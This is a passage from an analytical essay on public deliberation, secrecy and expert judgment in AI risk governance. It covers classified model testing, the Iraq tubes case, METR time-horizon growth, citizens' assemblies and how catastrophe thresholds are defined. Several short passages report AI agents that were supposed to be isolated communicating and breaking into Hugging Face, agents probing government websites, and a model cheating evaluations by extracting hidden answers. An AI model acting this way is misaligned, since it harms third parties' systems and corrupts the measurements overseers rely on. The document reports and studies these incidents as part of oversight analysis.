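Congress voted to authorize war within days. In March 2003, just before the invasion, the head of the United Nations nuclear inspectors reported that they had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything but rockets. Searches after the invasion did not find a centrifuge program either. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence had not supported the judgment that Iraq was rebuilding its program. The CIA had claimed that the tubes matched a centrifuge design from the 1950s, but the committee found that this was wrong. The tubes' walls were about three times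 as thick as those in the design. The committee also criticized the public version for leaving out dissent and uncertainty that the secret version contained.

Defenders of specialists can fairly point out that the specialists were right. The officials who made the mistake had clearances but knew less about centrifuges, and the way they counted opinions was also at fault. The case is still a problem for the specialist reply, because it shows that people can have access to secrets without the relevant expertise, and that an outsider who hears only the conclusion cannot tell whether it rests on access or expertise. The government could have told the public that its own centrifuge experts disagreed, without revealing anything about how centrifuges work.

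One famous failure does not show how often secret assessments are wrong, because accurate ones attract less attention and many remain secret. But the same kind of disclosure would be just as easy for AI. If the NSA and CAISI disagreed about whether a model had crossed the threshold, the government could publish the disagreement and each agency's position without releasing any test questions.

### Open secrets and hidden ones

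The political theorist Dennis Thompson proposed a rule for such cases in 1999. He accepted that some policies work only if the government keeps parts of them secret, but he thought that citizens cannot hold officials responsible for decisions they know nothing about. He concluded that a government may keep a secret only if the decision to keep it is public, so that citizens and their representatives can argue about whether the secrecy is justified. For example, voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing which cars they are.

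In 2010 the legal scholar David Pozen distinguished deep secrets, where outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about, from shallow ones, where they know officials are hiding something and have a rough idea what it is. Most secrets fall in between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. Thompson's rule in effect requires secrets to be shallow.

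| Secret | What the public could know |
|---|---|
| NNSA tests of Claude | Nothing for about seven months, then who ran the tests and on which models, but not the results |
| The NSA's hacking benchmark | That it exists and who controls it, but not the threshold |
| The end of CAISI's publications | What newspapers found out |
| The dispute over the aluminum tubes | That some specialists disagreed, but not who they were |

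The benchmark meets the minimum requirement of Thompson's rule because the president published the order that made it secret. The public can therefore argue about whether the test should be secret, as Koopman and Liu did. The decision to end CAISI's publications does worse, because the public learned of it from a newspaper and had no published reason that critics could assess.

A weakness of Thompson's rule is that people cannot judge whether a secret is worth keeping if they know only that it exists. Everyone knows roughly what the police are hiding when they use unmarked cars, but few people can guess what a classified hacking benchmark contains or what would happen if it leaked. Someone therefore has to see such secrets on the public's behalf.

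### Who can check for the public

Legislators are the usual choice for checking classified evidence. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can read secret documents and question the analysts who disagreed, and voters can remove them. The Senate's 2004 report on prewar intelligence about Iraq shows how thorough they can be, but it came out more than a year after the invasion. Members of Congress could read the full intelligence estimate on Iraq before they voted for war, but according to later press reports, only a handful of senators read more than its summary.

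Another method is to appoint someone to argue against the government. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the monitoring of suspected foreign agents, meets in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Since 2015 the law has required the court to appoint an independent adviser when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the court finds this inappropriate. The adviser can hold a clearance and argue against the government. The need for an opponent became clearer in 2019, when the Justice Department's inspector general examined four applications the court had approved to monitor a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign and found 17 significant errors or omissions.

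AI testing has no such advocate. One could be assigned to argue that the NSA had set its threshold too high or too low, and to make sure that a dissenting agency's reasons reached the people deciding. This would address the main failure in the Iraq case. The advocate would need technical advisers with clearances, since a lawyer alone might not notice that a tube's walls were too thick.

Liu suggested that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The centers already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on government funding, so they would be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure.

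A friendly government with its own intelligence and weapons experts can also provide a second opinion. Britain's AISI, which has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, has tested many leading models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But this check has become less reliable. Anthropic did not let AISI test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, and the institute's director said that no organization outside the United States had access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* then described reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British until American officials had tested them.

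Evaluators who work inside AI companies can see another kind of hidden evidence, the companies' own records, which can establish facts that a press release cannot. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, the evaluation organization, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack, which seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

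In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. The companies can still limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations, according to the Associated Press. The White House has not said how it will monitor a separate voluntary safety agreement that Trump made with AI companies that month. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role remains for government testing if companies are hiring their own evaluators.

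The two kinds of evaluator cannot replace each other. An embedded evaluator without a clearance could read every message that Claude's users send about nuclear weapons and still not know which were dangerous, while an NNSA official could recognize a dangerous message but would not normally see users' conversations. Anthropic and the NNSA used invented prompts instead of real conversations, and a reviewer with access to both the conversations and the classified information could check whether those prompts were realistic.

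Such a reviewer could not publish much of what she learned, but she could tell the public whether she had seen everything she asked for, whether anyone had refused her and whether the experts involved disagreed. A statement like that would have made the public version of the Iraq estimate far more useful.

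## Is AI developing too fast for public deliberation?

The last premise of the specialist reply is that AI develops too fast for public deliberation. Even if the public knew everything a reviewer with a security clearance knows, people would need time to discuss it. Companies release new models every few months, so a group of citizens could spend most of a year studying models that are obsolete by the time it reports.

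### Putting numbers on the argument

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's task time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff record how long skilled people take to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and have a model attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and the model usually finishes them several times faster.

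METR researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives about four months, and AISI calculated 4.2 months from METR's figures for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. In Anthropic's examples, its models could manage four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months.

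To find how much the horizon grows during a public process, divide the length of the process by the doubling time:

growth = 2^(months the process takes ÷ months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks AI models can manage doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, in nine months. Citizens who started by learning about models that could manage two-hour tasks would deliver their recommendations nine months later, when the best models could manage tasks of nine and a half hours.

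The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, has recorded how long public deliberation takes. In a citizens' assembly, randomly chosen members of the public hear from experts and affected groups, discuss the options and vote on recommendations. In *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of the OECD's 2020 study, Česnulaitytė found that assemblies averaged 90 members and met for an average of 18.8 days over 47 weeks. Citizens' juries, which are smaller, averaged 4.1 days over five weeks. In another chapter, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reported that about half of the processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. The table adds 12 weeks of preparation to the meeting times of the jury and the assembly.

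| Process | Total weeks | Growth, doubling every 4 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | 17 | 2.0 times | 1.5 times |
| Nine-month process | 39 | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| Citizens' assembly | 59 | 10.5 times | 3.8 times |

The speed argument is strong against a full assembly but much weaker against a jury. The assembly's average comes from only six cases, mostly about constitutional questions. Still, supporters of public deliberation accept part of the argument. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduced a checklist from the Kettering Foundation, which studies democracy, that rules out deliberation on any issue that needs an immediate response.

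### How far to trust the measure

Time horizon estimates have become unreliable for the strongest models. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours could not be trusted with the tasks it then had. AISI had the same problem with its hacking tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. Only six take eight hours or more, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. When a model never fails, testers cannot tell at what task length it would start to fail.

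Cheating by models makes these measurements less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it often exploited flaws in the tests, in one case by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if those attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

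In November, METR published an update whose title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It included much longer tasks, and the time horizon was still growing exponentially on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave a doubling time of 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. At that rate, the horizon would grow by a factor of 5.7 in nine months.

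Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such charts badly overstate what AI can do at work. He said data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research tasks, and that OpenAI's horizons grew far more slowly between June and October than the charts predict. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs.

The figure of 4.8 times therefore describes progress on well-defined software tasks, and danger need not grow at the same rate. The physical laboratory work that biological weapons require may slow the growth of that danger. Hacking is closer to what METR measures, and experts' estimates of progress there change quickly. AISI estimated a doubling time for hacking tasks of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Citizens briefed in November would have expected growth of 2.2 times over nine months, while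 the February estimate implied 3.8 times.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry that society will react too late is older than modern AI. Its best-known version comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what effects it will have. Once the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but impossible to foresee the air pollution they would cause.

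The dilemma affects anyone who wants to control a technology, including experts. It also weakens the speed argument, because the faster a technology spreads, the less time there is to change it easily. Claudia Chwalisz, who co-wrote the OECD chapter, argues in DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* that the speed of AI is a reason to involve the public sooner. She notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and that if governance lags years behind, people will already have settled into habits that nobody chose.

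Early deliberation is also difficult because citizens would have to discuss effects that nobody has seen yet. Experts would be guessing too, and the biosecurity forecasters were off by years about when AI would match teams of virologists.

The dilemma is also less severe for some hazards than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of regulation, concludes that societies have often controlled new technologies well when they already understood how the harm happens. For example, a new car engine still produces exhaust through familiar chemistry. AI help with a biological weapon partly fits this pattern, because a virus spreads in the same way whether the advice came from an AI or a person. Loss of control over AI does not fit it. The article lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities" among the hardest things to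 manage, a description that fits general-purpose AI.

Nuclear power shows how control can succeed even when accidents are hard to predict. Collingridge thought it the clearest case of his dilemma, but the article counts it as a success, partly because a few competent organizations run the reactors and build in several layers of protection. Similarly, a few companies develop the most advanced AI. But once a company releases an open-weight model, anyone can keep a copy that the company can no longer change.

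### Experts take months too

If nine months is too long for public deliberation, it is also too long for many expert processes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI took just over nine months. Drafting began on 30 September 2024, and the European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Independent experts led the work, and roughly a thousand companies, academics and civil society groups could contribute, but no randomly chosen citizens took part. The international report on AI safety that Bengio chairs took longer. Governments commissioned it in November 2023, the first full edition appeared in January 2025, and the next came out a year later.

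Excluding the public doesn't guarantee quick legislation. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, held nine closed meetings on AI with executives and other invited guests. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the meetings ended in a report, but bills on deceptive election material and high-risk AI systems failed to become law. They partly blame the secrecy, while Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations.

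This reply works for writing rules, which is slow whoever does it, but less well for measurement. METR needs a week or two to test a new model, and a panel of citizens could not test one at all. But experts sometimes fall behind on measurement too, as METR did for more than six months between its warning about long tasks and its November update.

### Limits that outlast the models

Deliberation does not have to keep up with every model if citizens discuss how much risk they will accept, since that probably changes more slowly than what AI can do. Citizens could set limits in advance, and experts could check each new model against those limits.

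Suppose an assembly decides that no company may release a model that more than doubles a beginner's chance of carrying out a biological attack. In the earlier invented example, AI raised that chance from 0.2% to 0.6%, so the rule would forbid the model's release. The rule would apply in the same way to a model that came out two years later. A rule against releasing models with a time horizon above 40 hours would become outdated. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was measured at 11 or 71 hours, depending on how the testers treated cheating, so the model could have either satisfied the rule or broken it.

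A British example suggests that citizens do give reasons that stay relevant as technology changes. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, commissioned a jury of 20 people on devices that record or stimulate the brain. According to Mondaq's *Beyond Special Category Data*, the jurors opposed using brain data to monitor employees' focus, because brains differ and workers cannot easily refuse their employer. Both objections would still apply to a better headset. Likewise, members of the public were able to rank AI risks in 2023 without knowing which models would exist three years later.

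Even so, nobody has shown that the public's tolerance for AI risk is stable, and it may well depend on the benefits. People who refuse a small risk of disaster for a better chatbot might accept it for a cure for cancer, so any limit needs a review date. Experts would also keep considerable discretion in applying the limit. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners could not determine whether AI had doubled their success, so a rule against AI that doubles beginners' success would have to state how sure the evaluators must be.

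### Faster ways to consult the public

Organizers can also shorten the process. The British jury met online three times in two weeks. In autumn 2026, about 150 randomly chosen EU citizens finished a three-month panel that made 23 recommendations on democracy after discussing topics including AI (*EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*, The Brussels Times). The citizens' climate assembly in Brussels is holding its fourth round, on digital technology, with about 65 residents (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*).

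Standing panels save time because their members are already recruited and trained. In Toronto, 28 residents advised the city's planners from 2015 to 2017. They had four days of training and then met for 11 full days, so planners could bring them a new question without recruiting anyone. A similar panel on AI could consider a new hazard within weeks.

The most ambitious proposal is in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford. She would begin with a worldwide consultation through AI chatbots, which already reach around a billion people. It would ask questions such as what AI should never be allowed to do, and produce a draft set of principles within months. Participants would then test and revise the draft in online discussions. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies would feed into a global one, which could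 approve, amend or replace the earlier versions. If time ran out before the later stages were finished, the draft principles would still be available.

The first stage has some precedent. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries in one week. But those users gave their opinions without hearing from experts or one another, which deliberation is supposed to add. Landemore conceded that chatbot users may not represent humanity, and that the models summarizing their answers have values that are often more extreme than the average person's. The companies subject to public limits would also control these models. Chwalisz made a related criticism of AI companies' existing experiments with public input, saying that the companies choose the questions and do not have to follow the answers.

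Landemore's later stages would deal with many of these problems, but they are slow. A national jury that meets for four days and hears opposing experts looks like a better compromise. It takes weeks, and a government or parliament can run it without depending on the companies' models.

### Slowing the models down

Companies partly choose the pace of AI, though the speed argument assumes that everyone must simply adapt to it. Developers showed in the summer of 2026 that they can pause training. Axios reported that OpenAI suspended some of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic wrote at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. The same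 month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation within the industry and between countries on how fast to go in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) responded that a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could set the pace of AI development. But an assembly could take more than a year to decide, and the companies would set the pace in the meantime.

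The pauses were also short, and companies called them for their own security reasons. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in two weeks. To give citizens nine months to deliberate without the models advancing, every leading developer would have to stop for that long, and any company that continued would gain on the others.

METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October and published its findings in November. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's own team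 had not expected much acceleration (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

The pace of AI development is a choice, but no public body currently makes it. A government that wanted more time for public deliberation would need the power to order a delay, and probably agreement with other governments.

### Hazards nobody has discussed

Limits set in advance cannot cover every new hazard, but broad limits can cover some that people do not foresee. Few citizens would have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, but a rule against AI systems breaking into other people's computers would have covered it. No rule would cover a hazard that causes a new kind of harm or forces a choice between harms that nobody had compared.

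One answer is to let experts act at once and have the public review the decision later. American drug law does something similar. When a dangerous new drug appears, the Drug Enforcement Administration can ban it temporarily without the usual scientific review. The ban expires after two years unless the agency extends it for up to a year or makes it permanent.

The agency's record also shows how temporary measures can last. In 2018 the DEA used this power to ban a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, including many that nobody had yet made. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2025. Legislators may have been right to do so, but by then the policy had been in force for years, and police and prosecutors were relying on it. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to the emergency measure too.

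Temporary delegation would be more acceptable if experts acting alone preferred steps that the public can undo. A three-month delay to a release disadvantages people who would have used the model, but a government can lift it, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

The experts also should not control when the review takes place, because they could keep declaring that the emergency had not ended. In Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking region, a permanent council of 24 randomly chosen citizens sets the agenda and decides when to convene a citizens' panel. A council with the same power over AI could call a jury as soon as experts used their emergency powers. The jury would finish in about four months at the OECD's average pace, with 12 weeks of preparation, or sooner if the council had recruited the jurors in advance.

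## Where do value choices enter expert risk assessment?

Since the 1950s, many philosophers of science have argued that experts cannot keep to the facts, because deciding how much evidence is enough depends on which mistakes one most wants to avoid. If they are right, a citizens' jury reviewing an emergency measure would start from an expert assessment that already contained value choices, so the jurors could not supply all the values themselves.

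### How much evidence is enough?

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known version of the argument. He wrote that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject one. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should want very good evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison, but can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

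Rudner argued that justifying a scientific idea involves a value judgment. People had already argued that values affect science because scientists choose which problems to study, and the usual answer was that this choice comes before the science begins. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, philosophers who wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s separated the discovery of an idea from its justification, which they hoped would rest on reason and evidence alone.

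Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Heather Douglas, who did most to revive the idea, illustrated it in 2000 with pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a 1978 experiment with the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about how many of the rats had cancer. Some slides were borderline, and a pathologist who most fears missing a carcinogen will call more of them malignant. AI evaluators face similar cases when they grade a model's laboratory instructions, since someone has to decide whether a half-correct step counts as correct.

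A short calculation shows how values change a decision when the facts are agreed. Suppose that a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise happens with probability p. Doing nothing costs p × L on average, so the safeguard is worth having when p × L is greater than C, or

p > C ÷ L

Two experts agree that the probability of a catastrophe is 1%. The first thinks the loss would be 50 times as bad as the cost of the safeguard, so she would adopt the safeguard only if the probability were above 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. The second thinks the loss would be 200 times as bad, so his threshold is 0.5%. At 1%, he would adopt the safeguard and she would not. More research on the probability will not settle their disagreement unless it moves the estimate above 2% or below 0.5%.

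The limit also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company paying for the safeguard would bear only a tenth of the second expert's loss, and considered only that share, its loss would be 20 times the cost and it would wait until the probability passed 5%. Its engineers could have exactly the same beliefs about the danger as he does.

Ordinary statistical practice involves a value choice of this kind. When AI makes no difference, a test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The 2025 laboratory trial with beginners would have missed a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time. Anyone who read "no significant difference" as "no danger" would accept a risk of missing that doubling about 13 times as high as the risk of a false alarm. That might be reasonable for belt buckles, where a mistake does little harm. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that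 conceded there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

Companies have also made opposite choices when evidence was inconclusive. Anthropic treated missing evidence about Claude Opus 4 as a reason for caution, while Reflection AI was reassured by a trial that could not measure whether AI helped.

### Can experts report only the odds?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey disagreed with Rudner's view that a scientist's job includes accepting or rejecting hypotheses. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a batch of polio vaccine that tests suggest is free of live virus. The evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The scientist who tested the batch may not know how it will be used, and so may not know how bad a mistake would be. Jeffrey argued that scientists should therefore report how probable a hypothesis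 is and leave others to decide what to do. The argument is clearer for a general finding, such as a law of physics, because people will rely on it in thousands of decisions with different stakes.

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of 1% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 1%, and has had to decide that the evidence for that figure is good enough. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that the figure only expresses how strongly the scientist believes a claim. That answer works for one person's belief but less well for an official estimate, because somebody has to decide which studies to include, how long to keep looking and when to publish.

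In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz offered another defense of value-free advice. He argued that scientists can hedge a claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt, by giving a range or by saying only that something is possible. Active Site did roughly this when it said its trial gave some confidence that there was no large effect. Hardly anyone could dispute that statement, whatever they thought about biological weapons.

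A well-hedged claim may not help with the decision, however. In the forecasting survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the answers about a large outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. That range accurately reflects the disagreement, but someone whose limit is 0.5% cannot tell from it whether to act. Policymakers will press the experts for something more definite. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepted that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defended his conclusion for people who advise governments. Her case rests partly on how advisers have to report their results. An adviser who must choose between "low" and "medium" has to round her beliefs up or down, and the direction matters to whoever relies on her advice.

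AI safety frameworks require staff to turn uncertain estimates into definite classifications. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, treated Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, as a measuring instrument that converts test scores and red-teaming results into a safety level. The framework has no place for a statement such as "a 20% chance that this model gives significant help", so staff must decide how sure they need to be before saying that a model has reached the next level. Kasirzadeh recommended a wider safety margin at the higher levels, which would put some models in a stricter class even when their estimated risk was below the usual line. A wider margin produces more false alarms and fewer missed dangers, and expertise in virology is not enough to decide which balance is right.

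The process in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework slightly resembles Jeffrey's division of labor. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. But the group recommends a verdict on the model and its safeguards, so its advice already includes its own view of how much risk is acceptable. The company whose leaders make the decision also sells the model. Jeffrey's scheme would require the experts to publish their probabilities and somebody else to choose the limit on acceptable risk.

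### What counts as a catastrophe?

An expert can give a probability only after someone has defined the event. Several definitions of an AI catastrophe use numbers, including one from the largest recent survey of experts on AI risk. The survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), asked 272 people how severe 24 kinds of harm might become.

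The table compares their definition with three others. An event meets a definition if it reaches either the human or the financial threshold. The last column divides the financial threshold by the number of people, taking OpenAI's "thousands" as 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion.

| Definition | Human harm | Financial harm | Money per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | $20 million |
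| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About $100 million |
| Forecasting question by Parry and colleagues | More than 100,000 people killed | $1 trillion | $10 million |
| The 272-expert study | More than 1 million people killed | More than $100 billion | $100,000 |

The human thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. The exchange rates in the last column differ by a factor of about 1,000, although probably nobody meant to set one. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13 million in 2023. In the expert study, a financial loss equivalent to about 7,600 deaths at that rate counts as catastrophic, but an epidemic that kills 900,000 people does not, unless it also does enough damage of another kind.

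Different definitions of catastrophe can classify the same event differently. A hypothetical cyberattack that shut down hospitals and power stations, killed 60 people and destroyed $30 billion of property would be catastrophic under SB 53, provided it was a single incident of a kind the law lists. It would fall well short of OpenAI's definition. On the scale that Saeri and colleagues used, the deaths would be "substantial", and the $30 billion loss would fit no category, because "severe" losses stop at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones start at $100 billion.

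Saeri and colleagues explained how that gap arose. Their first draft set the threshold for catastrophic losses at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey thought this too low, and estimates suggested that some of the risks already cost more than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion, which also matched earlier work on global catastrophes. This was reasonable if "catastrophic" means something exceptional. But it also meant that existing harms between the two thresholds no longer counted as catastrophes. A different group of testers might have concluded that a catastrophe was already under way.

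Some thresholds have no published reasoning behind them. Kasirzadeh complained that Anthropic's 2023 definition, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, lacked a rigorous justification. She asked why the threshold was not 10,000 deaths or 100,000, and wrote that the choice raises questions of "authority and power in defining the value of human life". She also warned that a company could argue for a higher death threshold to put its model in a lower risk class.

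### Which dangers get onto the list?

Besides numbers, a definition can include rules about causation. Anthropic's 2023 definition, since replaced, counted a disaster only if an AI model caused it directly and it would not have happened otherwise. Kasirzadeh objected that many disasters have several causes. AI might set off an arms race that ends in war, or several models might together pose a danger that none poses alone. Suppose the limit is an extra 0.1% chance of disaster per model, and ten companies each release a model that adds 0.05%. Every company is within the limit, but together the models add about 0.5%.

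OpenAI has published the most explicit rules for choosing categories. Its April 2025 framework tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to severe harm, the company must be able to measure the relevant ability, and the harm must be severe as defined in the table. The danger must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with 2021 tools. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to repair.

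Each criterion has a practical reason. A company that cannot measure an ability cannot tell when a model has crossed a threshold, and delaying one model does little about a danger that already exists without it. But the criteria also determine which victims the framework considers, and neither the novelty test nor the last test depends on how many people die. A hospital AI system that gives slightly worse care to one group of patients for twenty years fails the novelty test because hospitals did this before AI. It probably fails the last test too, because the harm is slow and a hospital could correct it.

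Applying the criteria changed OpenAI's list. The 2023 version tracked persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. The 2025 version dropped it and left the problem to the company's rules on how people may use its products. It also moved nuclear and radiological dangers from the tracked categories to a list for further research. Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both companies employ capable experts and had access to much the same published research on persuasion. They reached opposite answers because they asked different questions about what a framework is for.

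### Whom did the largest survey ask?

When experts disagree about values, the choice of experts affects the result. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is unusually useful here because they published so much about who took part.

The study used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all of them. For each kind of harm, the experts divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, once assuming that nobody added new safeguards and once assuming "pragmatic" ones that were worth their cost. Participants rated only the harms they considered themselves expert in, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one.

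| Kind of harm | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities in AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

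Eighteen of the 24 harms had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe without new safeguards, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more with them. Saeri and colleagues warned against treating the 18 as independent disasters, which at 10% each would put the chance of at least one at 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. They did not ask about the combined probability, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

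The method of averaging also matters because the published figures are means, which a few very worried people can raise a long way. If nine experts say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Forecasters in the earlier biosecurity surveys reported medians. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, where the choice between mean and median has the largest effect.

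Averaging the five severity levels involves another value choice. A harm that everyone is sure will be halfway between "substantial" and "severe" scores 3.5. A harm with an even chance of being "minor" or "catastrophic" (more than a million deaths or comparable damage) also scores 3.5. Anyone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcome would rank the second harm far higher.

The experts ranked the harms somewhat differently when asked to name the three that worried them most. Cyberattacks and weapons came first, chosen by 27%. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth, though it ranked only twentieth by severity. The difference may be partly because everyone could vote on every harm in this question.

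The specialists' concerns went beyond a short list of weapons, hacking and loss of control. They estimated that five harms had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe even with pragmatic safeguards, including environmental damage, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. None of these three is likely to pass OpenAI's five criteria. The criteria may still be right, since testing a model before release is a poor way to reduce unemployment. But a company cannot defend its list by saying it contains the harms experts fear most.

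The participants came from 37 countries, though not in proportion to population. The table gives shares of those who answered each question. Only 211 people gave a region.

| | Share |
|---|---|
| Region | North America 43%, Europe 36%, Asia 8%, Oceania 7%, Middle East 3%, Latin America and the Caribbean 1%, Africa 1% |
| Gender | Male 68%, female 26%, other 5% |
| Employer | University 45%, other research organization 24%, other company 13%, other organization 9%, government 5%, leading AI company 4% |

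Two of the 211 participants who gave a region listed Africa, which has almost a fifth of the world's people. Only nine people said they worked for a leading AI company, so the survey provides little evidence about whether the people who write safety frameworks share these views.

Recruitment may have mattered more than geography. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Most of the other respondents presumably nominated themselves through a public form or came through professional networks. Saeri and colleagues warned that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. They added that people may be especially worried about the subjects they specialize in, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than practiced forecasters do.

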